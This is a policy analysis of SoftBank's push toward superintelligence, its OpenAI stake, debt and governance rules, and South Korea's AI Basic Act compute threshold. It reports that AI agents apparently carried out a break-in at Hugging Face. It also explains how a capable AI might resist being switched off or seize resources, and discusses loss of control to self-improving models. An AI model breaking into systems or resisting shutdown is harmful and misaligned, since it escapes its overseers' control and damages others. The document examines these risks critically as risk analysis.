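The figure of 10,000 is no clearer. Son told President Lee that the human brain and a goldfish's differ by that factor, but RTÉ's report gives no unit, and the ratio would depend on whether he was counting brain cells, speed or solved problems. Nobody could test whether a model had reached 10,000, so the figure could not serve as a threshold either.

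Son told CNBC that ten years had been a conservative answer, because such predictions shock people, and that in 2024 he had really been thinking of four. Four years from 2024 and two years from 2026 both end in 2028, so his private date hadn't changed. By his own account, he gave shareholders a date about six years later than the one he believed. He also gave two different timelines for AGI in June 2024, three to five years at the meeting and "less than ten years" in a letter dated the same day, *CEO Message* (Son, 2024).

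The target has also become easier. In the CNBC interview, Son said AI would surpass people in 70 to 80 per cent of fields in the next few years, and might be ten times better than an ordinary person in many of them. In 2024 he would have called that AGI and expected it between 2027 and 2029. Part of the apparent acceleration comes from his now calling it superintelligence.

He has also changed his account of how ASI would arise. In 2024 he expected many AGI models to form a network and stimulate each other's progress. In 2026 he expected one model to design the next until human engineers were no longer clever enough to take part. OpenAI provided some evidence of a step in that direction in February 2026, when it said that its model GPT-5.3-Codex had helped with its own development by debugging training, managing deployment and analysing test results. That work is useful but falls far short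 of designing a successor alone.

### The four corners

In June 2025 Son first declared that SoftBank would become the world's leading "ASI platform provider". In SoftBank Group's *Message from Our CEO* (2025), he explained that a platform provider is at the core of its industry, as Google and Apple are in theirs. A year later, in *CEO Message*, Son (2026) compared his strategy to the board game Othello, in which a player who takes the four corners can quickly turn the game around. SoftBank's corners are AI models, chips, data centres and robots. OpenAI's models need data centres, which need processors and electricity, and robots would let the models do physical work.

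SoftBank's position in AI models comes from its stake in OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT. On 27 February 2026 it agreed to invest another $30 billion, bringing its total investment to $64.6 billion for a stake of about 13 per cent, according to SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). The two companies also have a joint business in Japan. In February 2025 they announced a product for large firms, provisionally named Cristal intelligence. SoftBank planned to test it on 2,500 of its group's business systems, including payroll and sales, before offering it to others. Adnkronos (2026) reported that a service to help Japanese companies adopt AI would start in February 2026.

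SoftBank relies mainly on Arm for chips, a British processor designer it bought in 2016 for 3.3 trillion yen. It owns roughly 90 per cent of Arm, according to Swissinfo's *Masayoshi Son Calls AI Bubble Talk an 'Insult,' Delays Retiring*. Arm licenses designs to other companies and has begun to sell its own chips. Chatbots depended mostly on graphics processors, which do many calculations in parallel, but Son expects AI agents to need more of the general-purpose processors that Arm designs. SoftBank has also bought two smaller chip designers, Graphcore and Ampere.

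SoftBank's best-known data centre project is Stargate, a plan with OpenAI to build computing capacity in the United States. President Trump announced it in January 2025 as a $500 billion project. In March 2026 SoftBank announced a site in Ohio with a 10-gigawatt data centre and a power plant of the same capacity, and in May it announced 5 gigawatts of data centres in France. Hammer (2026) reported in *7 Milliarden US-Dollar Verlust* that another project, in Malaysia, would begin with $1.85 billion and eventually reach at least 5 gigawatts.

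At SoftBank World 2026, Son said AI data centres would need about 3 terawatts of generating capacity by 2040, 200 times the combined capacity planned for the Ohio and France sites. He put the necessary investment at $5 trillion a year and justified it by forecasting AI revenue of about $46 trillion a year, a fifth of world output, with half of that revenue as profit. A 50 per cent margin is hard to reconcile with his view, reported by Swissinfo, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can all grow a hundredfold despite stiff competition, because competition usually lowers margins.

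In October 2025 SoftBank agreed to buy the robotics business of the Swiss engineering group ABB for $5.4 billion. It wanted to put AI into machines that already work in factories and warehouses. China has since blocked the purchase, according to TNOnline's *SoftBank tem prejuízo trimestral com perdas extraordinárias ligadas a data centers*.

As the ABB case shows, SoftBank's corners are less secure than those in Othello, where a corner disc can't be turned over. Its position in models is the least secure, because its 13 per cent stake in OpenAI gives it a share of the profits but no control over what OpenAI trains or releases. OpenAI, which unlike SoftBank signed the Seoul commitments, therefore makes the main safety decisions about the models in Son's plan.

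### Debt, and a limit with a number

SoftBank raised part of the money by selling shares and borrowing. The Business Times' *SoftBank Q2 profit more than doubles to 2.5 trillion yen* lists a $5.8 billion sale of Nvidia shares in October 2025, bonds in three currencies, and short-term loans of $8.5 billion for OpenAI and $6.5 billion for Ampere. According to Constantin's *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands* (2026), the final $10 billion for OpenAI came from the largest high-yield corporate bond sale on record. High-yield bonds pay more interest because lenders see a greater risk of default.

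OpenAI has become SoftBank's main source of profit. In the financial year to March 2026, the group's Vision Fund made $46 billion, of which roughly $45 billion came from the rising value of the OpenAI stake, according to TechCentral.ie's *SoftBank's Vision Fund posts $46bn profit thanks to OpenAI* (2026). These are paper gains, and SoftBank cannot sell the stake on a stock exchange because OpenAI is unlisted. At the end of September 2026, SoftBank had paid $54.6 billion for the stake and valued it at $99.6 billion. By assets, SoftBank has depended more on Arm, which made up 51 per cent of the value in Son's June 2025 breakdown, compared with 27 per cent for the investment funds that hold the OpenAI stake.

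On 24 June 2026, Son told shareholders that calling AI a bubble was "blasphemy against AI", according to AsiaOne's *Talk of a bubble is 'blasphemy against AI', says SoftBank's Son* (2026). SoftBank's shares reached a record that month but lost more than half their value by November. On 10 November the company reported a quarterly loss of $7.1 billion, its first in almost two years. The loss included $3.7 billion for unrecoverable advance payments on power equipment for American data centres, according to Min Jeong Lee's *SoftBank posts $7 bn loss as US data centre costs mount*. SoftBank spent 461.9 billion yen on financing in the same quarter, according to *SoftBank Quartalszahlen*, on a German investment site.

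The loss does not show that the bet on OpenAI has failed. OpenAI recently raised about $11 billion after seeking $30 billion, but the new investors valued the company at $1.25 trillion. At that price, a 13 per cent stake would be worth about $160 billion, well above the value in SoftBank's accounts. It is hard to predict the outcome from Son's record, since he made a fortune from the Chinese online retailer Alibaba but lost heavily on the office company WeWork.

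SoftBank limits its borrowing with a loan-to-value ratio, its adjusted net debt divided by the value of its holdings. Son promised in 2024 to keep this below 25 per cent in normal market conditions, and at the end of September 2026 it was 15.9 per cent. If the debt stayed the same, the holdings would have to lose

1 − 15.9/25 ≈ 36 per cent

of their value before SoftBank reached the limit. The exception for abnormal markets is a weakness, because a crash is when the debt would be most dangerous. Still, this is a number stated in advance that SoftBank measures and reports, much like the thresholds that the Seoul signatories promised for their models.

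Son aims to raise the group's net asset value, its holdings minus its debt, from 74 trillion yen in June 2026 to 1,000 trillion in 2042, which requires growth of almost 18 per cent a year. A long pause in AI development would make this target much harder to reach. His financial interest in speed is a reason to examine his arguments carefully, although it does not make them wrong.

### Fewer deaths

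Son wants ASI partly because he thinks it might prevent deaths. In his 2024 letter, he describes his father's death from cancer and his mother's stroke, and says ASI could surely find ways to prevent such sorrows. He expects it to cut traffic accidents to a ten-thousandth of today's level and to spare people the suffering caused by earthquakes and pandemics. According to Quartz, he added wars and a meteor strike to this list at that year's shareholder meeting.

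AI that helped researchers find treatments could save many lives without being close to 10,000 times as intelligent as they are. The size of Son's promise is harder to defend. He does not explain why a machine 10,000 times as intelligent as people would reduce accidents by the same factor. In a country with 3,000 road deaths a year, that reduction would mean about one death every three years. Even a perfect driver cannot stop a car on ice faster than its tyres allow. Doctors also need years to learn whether a new cancer drug keeps patients alive, however quickly a machine designs it.

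Suppose, with an invented figure, that ASI would prevent 10 million deaths a year. Delaying it by a year would then cost 10 million lives, which is a serious argument for speed. But a catastrophe that killed everyone would cost about 8 billion, so the delay would save more lives than it cost if it reduced the chance of such a catastrophe by more than

10 million / 8 billion = 0.125 percentage points.

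Many of the AI researchers surveyed in 2024 put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment above 10 per cent. Anyone who thinks the risk of extinction alone is 10 per cent should accept a year's delay if it would remove just over an eightieth of that risk.

The best argument for Son's position is that waiting might not reduce the risk. If engineers can learn to control very capable systems only by building them, people would die because of the delay and engineers would learn little from it. How much they would learn depends on what researchers do with the extra year. They could, for example, test existing models for deception or find out whether safeguards survive retraining.

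### "ASI does not eat protein"

When Son met President Lee in Seoul, he compared people's future relationship with ASI to a pet's relationship with its owner. He said that people try to make their pets happy and live in peace with them, and that ASI would have no need to eat people because it "does not eat protein". Lee laughed and said he was "a bit concerned now".

This is partly right, because hunger and fear make animals dangerous to one another, and a machine need not have either. Anyone who predicts a superintelligence that hates people, as in films, would need to explain where the hatred came from.

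In Taylor's article, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton takes the opposite view of machines much more intelligent than people, asking, "How do we survive that?" The usual explanation in AI safety for why such a machine would be dangerous is known as instrumental convergence. A system pursuing almost any large goal will do better with more resources, and it will fail if someone switches it off. It might therefore take things people need, or resist their attempts to stop it, without any wish to hurt them. People have similarly destroyed the homes of many animals they never wanted to eat. Even if ASI does not eat protein, it would still need resources such as electricity, and Son himself expects AI to need 3 terawatts of generating capacity.

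A superintelligence might still harm no one, since developers may learn to train systems that accept limits and allow people to switch them off. But its lack of an appetite, which Son offers as a reason not to worry, does not show that it would be safe.

Son also conceded more than he seems to have intended when he used the comparison with pets to reassure the president. A goldfish with a kind owner does not choose its bowl or its food, and it cannot leave. If people lived as the contented pets of a superintelligence, their situation would meet the definition of loss of control in Naver's 2024 framework, which Naver had listed as a catastrophe, even if the superintelligence never killed anyone.

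Son may accept losing control of AI. *Masayoshi Son warns that humans cannot manage or teach AI* (2025), an article on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, reports that Kim Yong-beom, a policy adviser to Lee, said after the meeting that Son thought people should stop believing they could manage or control AI.

### Wisdom by definition

In his June 2025 letter, Son warned that AI more capable than people "could pose significant risks" if it lacked empathy or care. He then dismissed the worry, saying he did not believe AI was "that foolish", since humanity had created and nurtured it. But models also learn from what people write about fraud and cruelty, and their makers may reward the wrong behaviour by mistake. A system could understand kindness and still pursue other goals.

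In a June 2026 letter, Son wrote that ASI should mean superintelligence "guided by wisdom" that works in harmony with human reason and morality. A superintelligence that harmed people would then not count as ASI, but excluding it from the definition would not make anyone safer. The definition could still give engineers a useful aim if someone devised a test of wisdom that a system could fail, though Son doesn't propose one in the letter.

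In the same letter he called ASI "a tool, a colleague, and a partner" that would not replace people. But at SoftBank World 2026 he said that the age of humans as the highest form of life on Earth would end, for better or worse, and that nobody could stop it.

Son has also argued since 2023 that nobody can stop ASI. He told an audience that year that refusing AI was like refusing to drive a car or use electricity. But cars spread even though governments required licences, brakes and insurance. Son's plan for building ASI would also take trillions of dollars and enormous amounts of electricity, so investors and voters would have many chances to slow it down.

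### What Son said as others slowed down

In June 2026 Anthropic warned that people could lose control of systems that design their own successors, and suggested that it might be wise for the leading laboratories to jointly slow such work. In his CNBC interview, which appeared a day later, Son said that superintelligence would arrive through the same process. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *SoftBank CEO Predicts Superintelligent AI Within Two Years, Urges Governance* (2026), classified this prospect as a plausible hazard and noted the lack of governance frameworks, although an AI system wrote the summary.

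Several developers paused parts of their work that summer and autumn, and some of their leaders called for a slower pace. Son spoke more cautiously in Kyoto on 4 October, saying that superintelligence in the wrong hands could become "super dangerous" and that countries would have to build trust to control the threat. Constantin reports that Bloomberg called the remark uncharacteristic and mentioned it in the context of recent security breaches by AI models. SoftBank had paid the last $10 billion of its OpenAI investment three days before Son's remark.

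Son's warning was narrower than Anthropic's. "Wrong hands" suggests misuse by people. Trust between governments could help with that, but it would do much less about a system that nobody could control. Son also did not call for a slower pace in the remarks Constantin quotes. *Masayoshi Son* (2026), nextbigwhat's 13 October summary of an undated interview, reports his argument that developers should accelerate AI and that technology, with ethical guidance, will solve the problems it creates. This could work for faults that appear gradually and allow time for repair, but if a model helped someone release a pathogen, a solution might come too late.

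SoftBank announced a change of plan on 10 November for commercial and political reasons. Chief financial officer Yoshimitsu Goto said the company had hurried to secure power equipment for its American data centres and would now carry out "a thorough reassessment". He added that it needed to watch the effects of the American midterm elections, in which candidates who had campaigned against data centres won.

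## SoftBank's AI governance: what its policies and filings say about risk

Most of the AI rules published under the SoftBank name come from SoftBank Corp., the mobile carrier. SoftBank Group Corp., the investor run by Masayoshi Son, held 40.1 per cent of the carrier's votes at the end of March 2026, according to the group's annual report. The carrier's subsidiary SB Intuitions trains the Sarashina family of Japanese language models. The carrier has the most detailed rules of the three companies, although SoftBank Group is the one that has made superintelligence its goal.

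### Which policy binds which company

The *SoftBank AI Ethics Policy*, in force since July 2022 and revised on 31 July 2026, covers SoftBank Corp. and 80 named affiliates, which do not include SoftBank Group Corp. The policy's seven principles concern human-centred AI, fairness, transparency, safety, privacy and security, education, and innovation.

| Company | Business | Main AI policy |
|---|---|---|
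| SoftBank Group Corp. | Invests in OpenAI, Arm and others | Statements on responsible AI in its code of conduct, and guidelines for AI developers, providers and users |
| SoftBank Corp. | Mobile and internet services | *SoftBank AI Ethics Policy* |
| SB Intuitions | Trains the Sarashina models | *SoftBank AI Ethics Policy* |
| SB OAI Japan | Sells a business package built on OpenAI's products | *SoftBank AI Ethics Policy* |
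| LY Corporation | Yahoo! JAPAN and the messaging app LINE | Its own Basic Policy on AI Ethics |

The two SoftBank companies and OpenAI launched the joint venture SB OAI Japan in November 2025 (SoftBank Group, 2025). The ethics policy therefore covers the company that sells OpenAI's products in Japan but not the one that finances OpenAI.

Under the policy's first principle, AI "should be used only as a decision-making aid", and people should be appropriately involved in designing and developing it. This would constrain Son's plans if it applied to them. If SB Intuitions let each model design the next, as Son expects AI developers to do, it would struggle to show that people were still appropriately involved, but OpenAI could do the same without breaching any SoftBank policy.

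A newer developer also seems to fall outside the policy. SoftBank Corp., NEC, Sony and Honda each took more than 10 per cent of a company that will build Japanese AI and aims to overtake the American and Chinese leaders, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank, Others Set Up New Firm to Develop High-Performance AI* (2026). SoftBank's engineers are expected to help. The list of 80 affiliates includes no such company, although SoftBank Corp. revised it more than three months after the news. The new developer may write its own rules, and it needs a threshold more than most of the affiliates do because it aims to overtake the leaders.

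### How SoftBank Corp. clears a service

SoftBank Corp. sorts uses of AI into four risk levels: prohibited, high, middle and low. It combines two sets of criteria to assign these levels, according to its April 2025 answers to the Hiroshima Process questionnaire. One set consists of the categories in the EU's AI Act and a list of sensitive Japanese sectors, such as finance, energy and healthcare. The other includes the number of users and the revenue it expects from the service.

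SoftBank Corp. would probably give a high-risk grade to a hypothetical agent that answers patients' calls for a hospital, because healthcare is on the list of sensitive sectors. The team building it would fill in a checklist during planning. Before release, the team would test for security weaknesses and hold a review meeting that included executives. After launch, it would hold further reviews every few months.

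SoftBank Corp. also puts commercial services through quality assurance and says of those that do not meet its standards, "we decide not to release them". This is firmer than Samsung's framework, in which developers choose a remedy and no result rules out a launch. But SoftBank Corp. does not publish the standards, so outsiders can't tell what would make a service fail.

Counting users and revenue makes sense for a telephone agent, because a fault can hurt more people when more people call. But it has the same weakness as Naver's test of how broadly people use a service: a dangerous chemistry model with few customers would be rated low-risk on both. Only the model's sector could raise its grade, and SoftBank Corp. does not list chemistry among its sectors.

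SoftBank Corp. names no catastrophic risk in its answers to the OECD. Its testers run a fixed set of adversarial prompts on generative models to check for harmful content, bias and privacy violations. When asked about systemic risks, the company described its review meetings and committees, much as the other Japanese firms did.

According to SoftBank Corp.'s web page *AI Ethics and Governance*, the department that uses an AI system is accountable for the risk decisions about it. Tadashi Iida, the chief AI governance officer, oversees the departments. He is also the company's chief risk officer and head of information security, which should help if a problem spans all three jobs. An AI Ethics Committee with outside experts gives advice, but a SoftBank Corp. manager chairs it, and it has no stated power to stop a launch.

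If a serious ethical or social incident occurs, the president leads an emergency headquarters that can report to the government. This would help if, for example, a faulty agent misled thousands of customers, because someone with authority over every department would already be in charge. But the headquarters forms only after the harm, so it does not replace a threshold that would trigger action before harm occurs.

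SoftBank Corp. also holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. Like Samsung's certificate for appliances, it is narrow, covering only the system behind TASUKI Annotation, a service that prepares data to make AI answers more accurate. It does not cover the training of Sarashina.

### Filters for Japanese models

SB Intuitions' safety work is mostly about recognising harmful text. In a slide presentation, SB Intuitions (2025) introduced Sarashina Guard, a model that classifies such text into categories including violence, hate speech, excessive reliance on AI, personal information, help with crime and dangerous acts. Weapons have no category of their own but could fall under help with crime or dangerous acts.

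The company compares its filter with Meta's Llama Guard by F1 score, a common measure that combines missed harm with false alarms:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of harmful texts the filter catches, FP the number of harmless texts it flags, and FN the number of harmful texts it misses. Suppose two filters each see 100 harmful requests. The first catches 99 and raises 60 false alarms, for a score of 198/259, or 0.76. The second catches 80 and raises 10 false alarms, for a score of 160/190, or 0.84. The second scores higher and would annoy fewer customers, but it misses 20 harmful requests while the first misses one. That may be acceptable for insults, but a developer would want to set a separate limit on misses for requests about weapons.

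Kavumba, Bertolissi and colleagues at SB Intuitions have since built WildGuardTestJP, a Japanese version of an English safety test. They translated it in several stages so that tricks in the English requests would still work in Japanese, and they used people and models to check the results. Filters designed mainly for English did worse on the Japanese text, which supports the Frontier Model Forum's concern that safeguards weaken outside English. SB Intuitions also trained its own filter, which performed as well as the best available.

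SoftBank Corp. says it publishes model cards for its publicly available models. Anyone can run these models without the Sarashina Guard filter. Neither Sarashina Guard nor WildGuardTestJP measures what the model itself can do, and neither does Kakao's safety score.

SB Intuitions works with two public bodies on AI safety. In February 2026, it began joint research with NICT, a national research institute for communications technology, that includes detecting and suppressing inappropriate output (SB Intuitions and NICT, 2026). The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティ評価環境 検討タスクフォース 検討報告書（2025年度版）* (2026) describes a task force, with SB Intuitions as a member, that is improving the government's tools for evaluating AI. The task force wants to avoid both unsafe AI that harms society and safe AI that is so inconvenient nobody wants it. Both projects could lead to tests for dangerous abilities,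 but neither gives the public body a say over the release of a Sarashina model.

SB Intuitions' *Announcement of Change in Representative Director* (2026) names Yoshihisa Ijiri, previously its chief research officer, as chief executive. He knows the models well, which would help him write a threshold, but he is now also responsible for the company's commercial success.

### What SoftBank Group asks of its companies

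SoftBank Group, the investor, has a lighter system. It set up an AI Governance Working Group under its risk and compliance committee in April 2024, and its legal department now coordinates the work. SoftBank Group assesses group companies every year through what it calls dialogue that respects their autonomy. When it develops or adopts AI for its own use, its Information Security Committee evaluates the project first.

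The committee could stop an unsafe chatbot from answering employees' questions, but SoftBank Group does not publish a threshold at which it must do so. The yearly assessments are broader and might cover the dangers of a model that a subsidiary trains. However, SoftBank Group does not list what it assesses or say whether OpenAI, in which it is a minority shareholder, counts as a group company for this purpose.

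On the same page, SoftBank Group says it is "working toward the realization of ASI" and promoting responsible AI so that everyone benefits. It does not discuss dangers specific to superintelligence. SoftBank Group and Arm are contributing $15.5 million to Carnegie Mellon University for joint research with Keio University in Tokyo. One of the four research areas is how autonomous AI can coexist with people, which could include keeping it under control. The others are languages and media, robots, and scientific discovery.

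### Superintelligence in the risk factors

SoftBank Group's disclosure to investors, *Risk Factors* (2026), current to 12 November 2026, mentions AI as a risk in many places. It mentions artificial superintelligence as something the company invests in and works towards, but never as a risk.

| Source of the risk | Loss that SoftBank Group describes |
|---|---|
| OpenAI slows or stops development for safety | The value of the stake falls |
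| Governments tighten rules on AI, chips or data centres | Investments don't develop as planned |
| Investors find its work on "Responsible AI" inadequate | Raising and investing money becomes harder |
| Attackers use AI against its companies | Services fail or data leaks |
| Criminals misuse SoftBank Corp.'s products | Customers lose trust in the company |
| People object to how others use Arm's products with AI | Arm's brand suffers |

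This list includes members of the public only as customers who might leave or critics who might complain. This is partly because the section is meant to cover risks that could affect an investor's decision, not to serve as a safety framework. SoftBank Group also lists Son's sudden absence as a risk and has a contingency plan for it, because he is so important to the business.

SoftBank Group warns that OpenAI could lose value by being careful, but not that it could lose value if one of its models helped to cause a disaster or escaped its operators' control. Even an investor who cared only about money would want to know how likely such an event was, because it could bring lawsuits, new laws and a long halt to development, and would probably cost shareholders far more than a pause of a few weeks.

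The chief risk officer, Kiyoshi Ichimura, treats AI in the same way. *Message from Our Chief Risk Officer (CRO)* (Ichimura, 2025), written "as we advance toward ASI", discussed wars, export controls and tariffs. The 2026 message of the same title (Ichimura, 2026) called AI a highly uncertain field because technology, competition and regulation change quickly. His office responds by testing whether SoftBank Group could still cover its costs if markets fell or lenders withdrew.

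In a statement that SoftBank Group published, an external director also describes Son's vision of superintelligence as having "significant uncertainty". The director responds to this uncertainty by recommending investment discipline to maximise shareholder value, although outside directors are best placed to ask Son what would make him slow down. The director acknowledges that some people question his or her independence, because the director's law firm has a relationship with the company.

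### What a 13 per cent shareholder can do

SoftBank Group tells investors that it has "only a limited ability to influence" OpenAI's strategy and decisions. According to Particle.news' *SoftBank's $60 Billion OpenAI Stake Raises Internal Alarm* (2026), a summary of press reports, insiders were uneasy that SoftBank had neither a board seat nor the right to send an observer to board meetings. SoftBank says it sends officers to some of the companies it invests in, but for OpenAI it mentions only monitoring.

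Ichimura writes that his office gets updates on the business and operations of major investments, including OpenAI, through the Vision Fund teams. SoftBank Group follows OpenAI's finances, performance indicators and progress against its business plan, but does not list safety tests among the things it follows. It does not discuss OpenAI's safety framework in its risk factors or its account of responsible AI.

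OpenAI is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. SoftBank Group warns that OpenAI may put this purpose ahead of shareholder value, which could conflict with "the Company's interests as an investor". The warning is honest, and a lawyer would probably insist on it, but it fits poorly with Son's claim that he wants superintelligence for the good of humanity. If that is SoftBank's mission, an OpenAI that put the public first would be serving it too.

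Events in 2026 tested this position. OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried out the July break-in at Hugging Face. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after further incidents. SoftBank Group made its last payment to OpenAI on 1 October, within a week of that news.

The payment is weak evidence of indifference, because SoftBank Group had signed the agreement in February and may have had no right to withhold the money. *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026), from 1 July, already gave 1 October as the date for the last part. SoftBank's later communications are stronger evidence. Min Jeong Lee's report on the November results records no remark by the chief financial officer about OpenAI's incidents or its pause. Two days after those results, SoftBank's risk factors still described a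 slowdown for safety as a possibility.

### Whether an investor needs its own policy

There is a good case for leaving the thresholds to OpenAI. Its staff have the models and the test results, and it has signed the Seoul commitments and published a framework. If each large shareholder added its own limits, OpenAI would have to follow several sets of rules written by people who had never tested a model. SoftBank Group also depends on OpenAI's value and counts a safety pause among its risks, so it might use any influence over the thresholds to loosen them. The public may therefore be safer while SoftBank Group has no board seat.

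But SoftBank does more than hold shares in OpenAI. A subsidiary is building a 1.2-gigawatt data centre in Texas as part of its work with OpenAI, SB OAI Japan sells OpenAI's products, and SoftBank Corp. has helped found a developer that wants to overtake the leaders. SoftBank makes its own decisions about these activities, and it cannot rely on OpenAI's framework to cover them.

SoftBank Group could adopt a policy on them without setting limits on OpenAI's models. For example, it could promise to make no new investment in a developer that has no published framework or has released a model above the developer's own threshold. It could also negotiate safety conditions before signing its next agreement, while it still has bargaining power. Ichimura's office already reviews large investments before they go to the board, and SoftBank Group says its investment teams consider sustainability, in which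 it includes responsible AI. The company could add safety questions to this existing review.

The promise would cost SoftBank Group money if a developer with good prospects failed the test, and the company might lose the deal to a less careful investor. It already accepts a similar cost by limiting its debt, which reduces how much it can invest.

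## What Korean law requires, and how far Korean models are from its compute threshold

A company could leave limits on dangerous models to the state. Japan and India rely mainly on guidelines, but South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places duties on companies that provide AI for sensitive uses and on developers of exceptionally powerful models. If those duties limited dangerous models as effectively as a company's own threshold, it would matter less that Naver and Samsung have not set one.

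The Act also requires companies to label the output of generative AI. The safety duties are separate, but the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that one system can be subject to both.

| | High-impact AI (Articles 33 to 35) | High-performance AI (Article 32) |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a system under the rules | Use in one of ten fields, with a serious enough risk | At least 10^26 FLOP of training compute, plus further conditions |
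| First duty | Review, before launch, whether the AI is high-impact | Identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's whole life |
| Other duties | A risk management plan, user protection, explanations, human oversight and records | A system for monitoring and handling safety incidents, and reports to the government |
| What qualified in January 2026, according to the government | Little beyond self-driving vehicles of level 4 or above | Nothing in the world |

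### Ten fields and a human signature

The ten fields are energy, drinking water, healthcare, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, decisions such as hiring and lending, transport, public services and the assessment of schoolchildren. Whether an AI system falls under one of them depends on where people use it, not on the company's industry, as the lawyer Lee Keun-woo explains in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026). A car-parts maker that uses AI to select job applicants comes under hiring.

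The company then considers how serious the risk is, including how often a fault could occur, how many people it could affect and how much a person actually takes part in the decision. A tool that ranks job applicants might count as high-impact, but one that corrects spelling in their applications would not. If the AI is high-impact, the company must be able to explain the main criteria behind its results and give an overview of the training data. It must also try to assess the effect on fundamental rights before it puts the AI into a product, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

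Officials and lawyers disagree about when human involvement exempts an AI system. At a briefing that ZDNet Korea covered, Kim Kyung-man, who heads AI policy at the science ministry, said that only fully automatic systems count. Lee replies, in effect, that a manager's signature is weak evidence of human control if the manager just copies the AI's ranking. If an AI ranks 1,000 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 50, a person makes the final choice, but the AI has already rejected 950 people. This system would probably be exempt under the ministry's interpretation but not under Lee's.

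It is also unclear who has to comply. In *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (Kim Dong-won, 2026), Kang Ji-won of the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee warns that because the Act applies to businesses that "provide" AI, a bank that builds its own loan-screening model could argue that it provides loans and only uses the AI. Kang wants the government to rule out this reading. Kang adds that some companies are considering a separate medium-risk group for services that could hurt consumers without being high-impact, much like Naver's "notable" grade.

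### The compute threshold

The rules for high-performance AI are much closer to the subject of the Seoul commitments. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *22일 세계 첫 'AI 기본법' 전면 시행…'미완의 출발'*, the government introduced them in case highly advanced AI escaped control. They therefore address the risk that Naver put first in 2024 but left out in 2026.

The enforcement decree, which supplies the details of the Act, sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. This is the total number of operations used in training, although some English summaries add "per second", which would make it a measure of computer speed. The US International Trade Administration also lists state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights as criteria, and ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* says a model must meet all of them, so compute alone is not enough.

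The rule applies only to models that meet all of the criteria, so it exempts a large but harmless model. It also exempts a dangerous model trained with less compute than the threshold, because the government never considers that model's risks. The threshold is 10^26 FLOP, which exempts almost every model.

A model above the compute threshold faces more scrutiny but is not banned. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft notice that covers risk assessment, mitigation, incident management and reporting deadlines. These duties resemble the first and third paragraphs of the Seoul text. Neither Baker Botts nor Cooley mentions a counterpart to the fourth paragraph, in which a company promises not to develop or deploy a model whose risk it cannot reduce. Kim Ha-na of the civic group Lawyers for a Democratic Society told Kyunghyang Shinmun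 that the Act should have a category of prohibited AI, as the EU's Act does.

### How far Korean models are from the line

The compute used to train a language model is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the total in FLOP, N the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training data. Each active parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when training adjusts the model. The largest Korean models are mixtures of experts, which use only a few of their specialised parts for each token, so the active parameters are far fewer than the total.

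*750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교* (Seo Hyo-bin, 2026) gives the sizes of the LG and SK Telecom models but not how much data they were trained on, so the last two columns are estimates that assume 10 trillion tokens for each model.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Estimated training compute | Share of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 | 750 billion | 37 billion | 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP | About 1/45 |
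| SK Telecom's A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP | About 1/50 |

The assumption about tokens could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion. With 30 trillion tokens, A.X K2 would still have used only about a seventeenth of the threshold. SK Telecom would have needed about 500 trillion tokens to reach it. The formula also leaves out some of the later training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. If that training had doubled the original estimate, the model would be at a twenty-fifth of the threshold. Even mistakenly using all 688 billion parameters in the original calculation would give 4.1 × 10^25, less than half the threshold.

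Naver appears not to have published the size of its largest model, so its training compute can't be estimated in the same way. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.7 trillion active parameters to reach the threshold, 45 times as many as LG's model has. A statement from the science ministry, reported by ZDNet Korea, is better evidence. The ministry said that no Korean company is in practice subject to the rule, because a developer would have to run tens of thousands of graphics processors for several months to reach the threshold.

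That description is about right. Assuming a plausible rate of 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per processor, 30,000 processors would need 96 days to reach 10^26. A thousand processors could supply A.X K2's estimated compute in about two months. But a developer with 100,000 would reach the threshold in 29 days, so the government's claim that no foreign model had qualified by January 2026 is much less certain than its claim about Korean models. The government may have relied on the further conditions. In September 2025 it already expected models above 10^26 FLOP to appear soon, according to The Asia Business Daily.

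For now, the compute rule mainly concerns foreign developers such as OpenAI and Google. Korea JoongAng Daily reported in *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026) that both are large enough in Korea that they must appoint a local representative.

SK Telecom plans a successor with at least a trillion parameters, according to Herald Business' *SK Telecom unveils 688-billion-parameter AI model ahead of government evaluation*. If it has a trillion, keeps the same proportion of them active and trains on 20 trillion tokens, it will use about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, still only a seventeenth of the threshold. If the company's training compute instead grew fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI gives for frontier models, it would multiply by 50 in

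ln 50 / ln 5 ≈ 2.4 years,

and SK Telecom would cross the line around the start of 2029.

A company could make its models much more capable without getting much closer to the law's compute threshold. SK Telecom's A.X K2 has 33 billion active parameters, the same number as its predecessor, A.X K1, but its average score on 14 benchmarks is 32.2 percentage points higher. An Se-jun (2026) reports in *SKT 독파모 개발 총괄 "A.X K2, 일하는 AI로 무게중심 옮겨"* that the head of the company's model team credited carefully selected data more than training volume.

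### A small fine that nobody yet pays

The maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won, about 20,000 dollars, which is trivial compared with the cost of running tens of thousands of processors for months. The government has, in principle, suspended investigations and fines for at least the first year, and Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that officials may extend this period. Lee Keun-woo reminds companies that the duties already apply. A company that concludes its AI is not high-impact should keep a record of its reasons.

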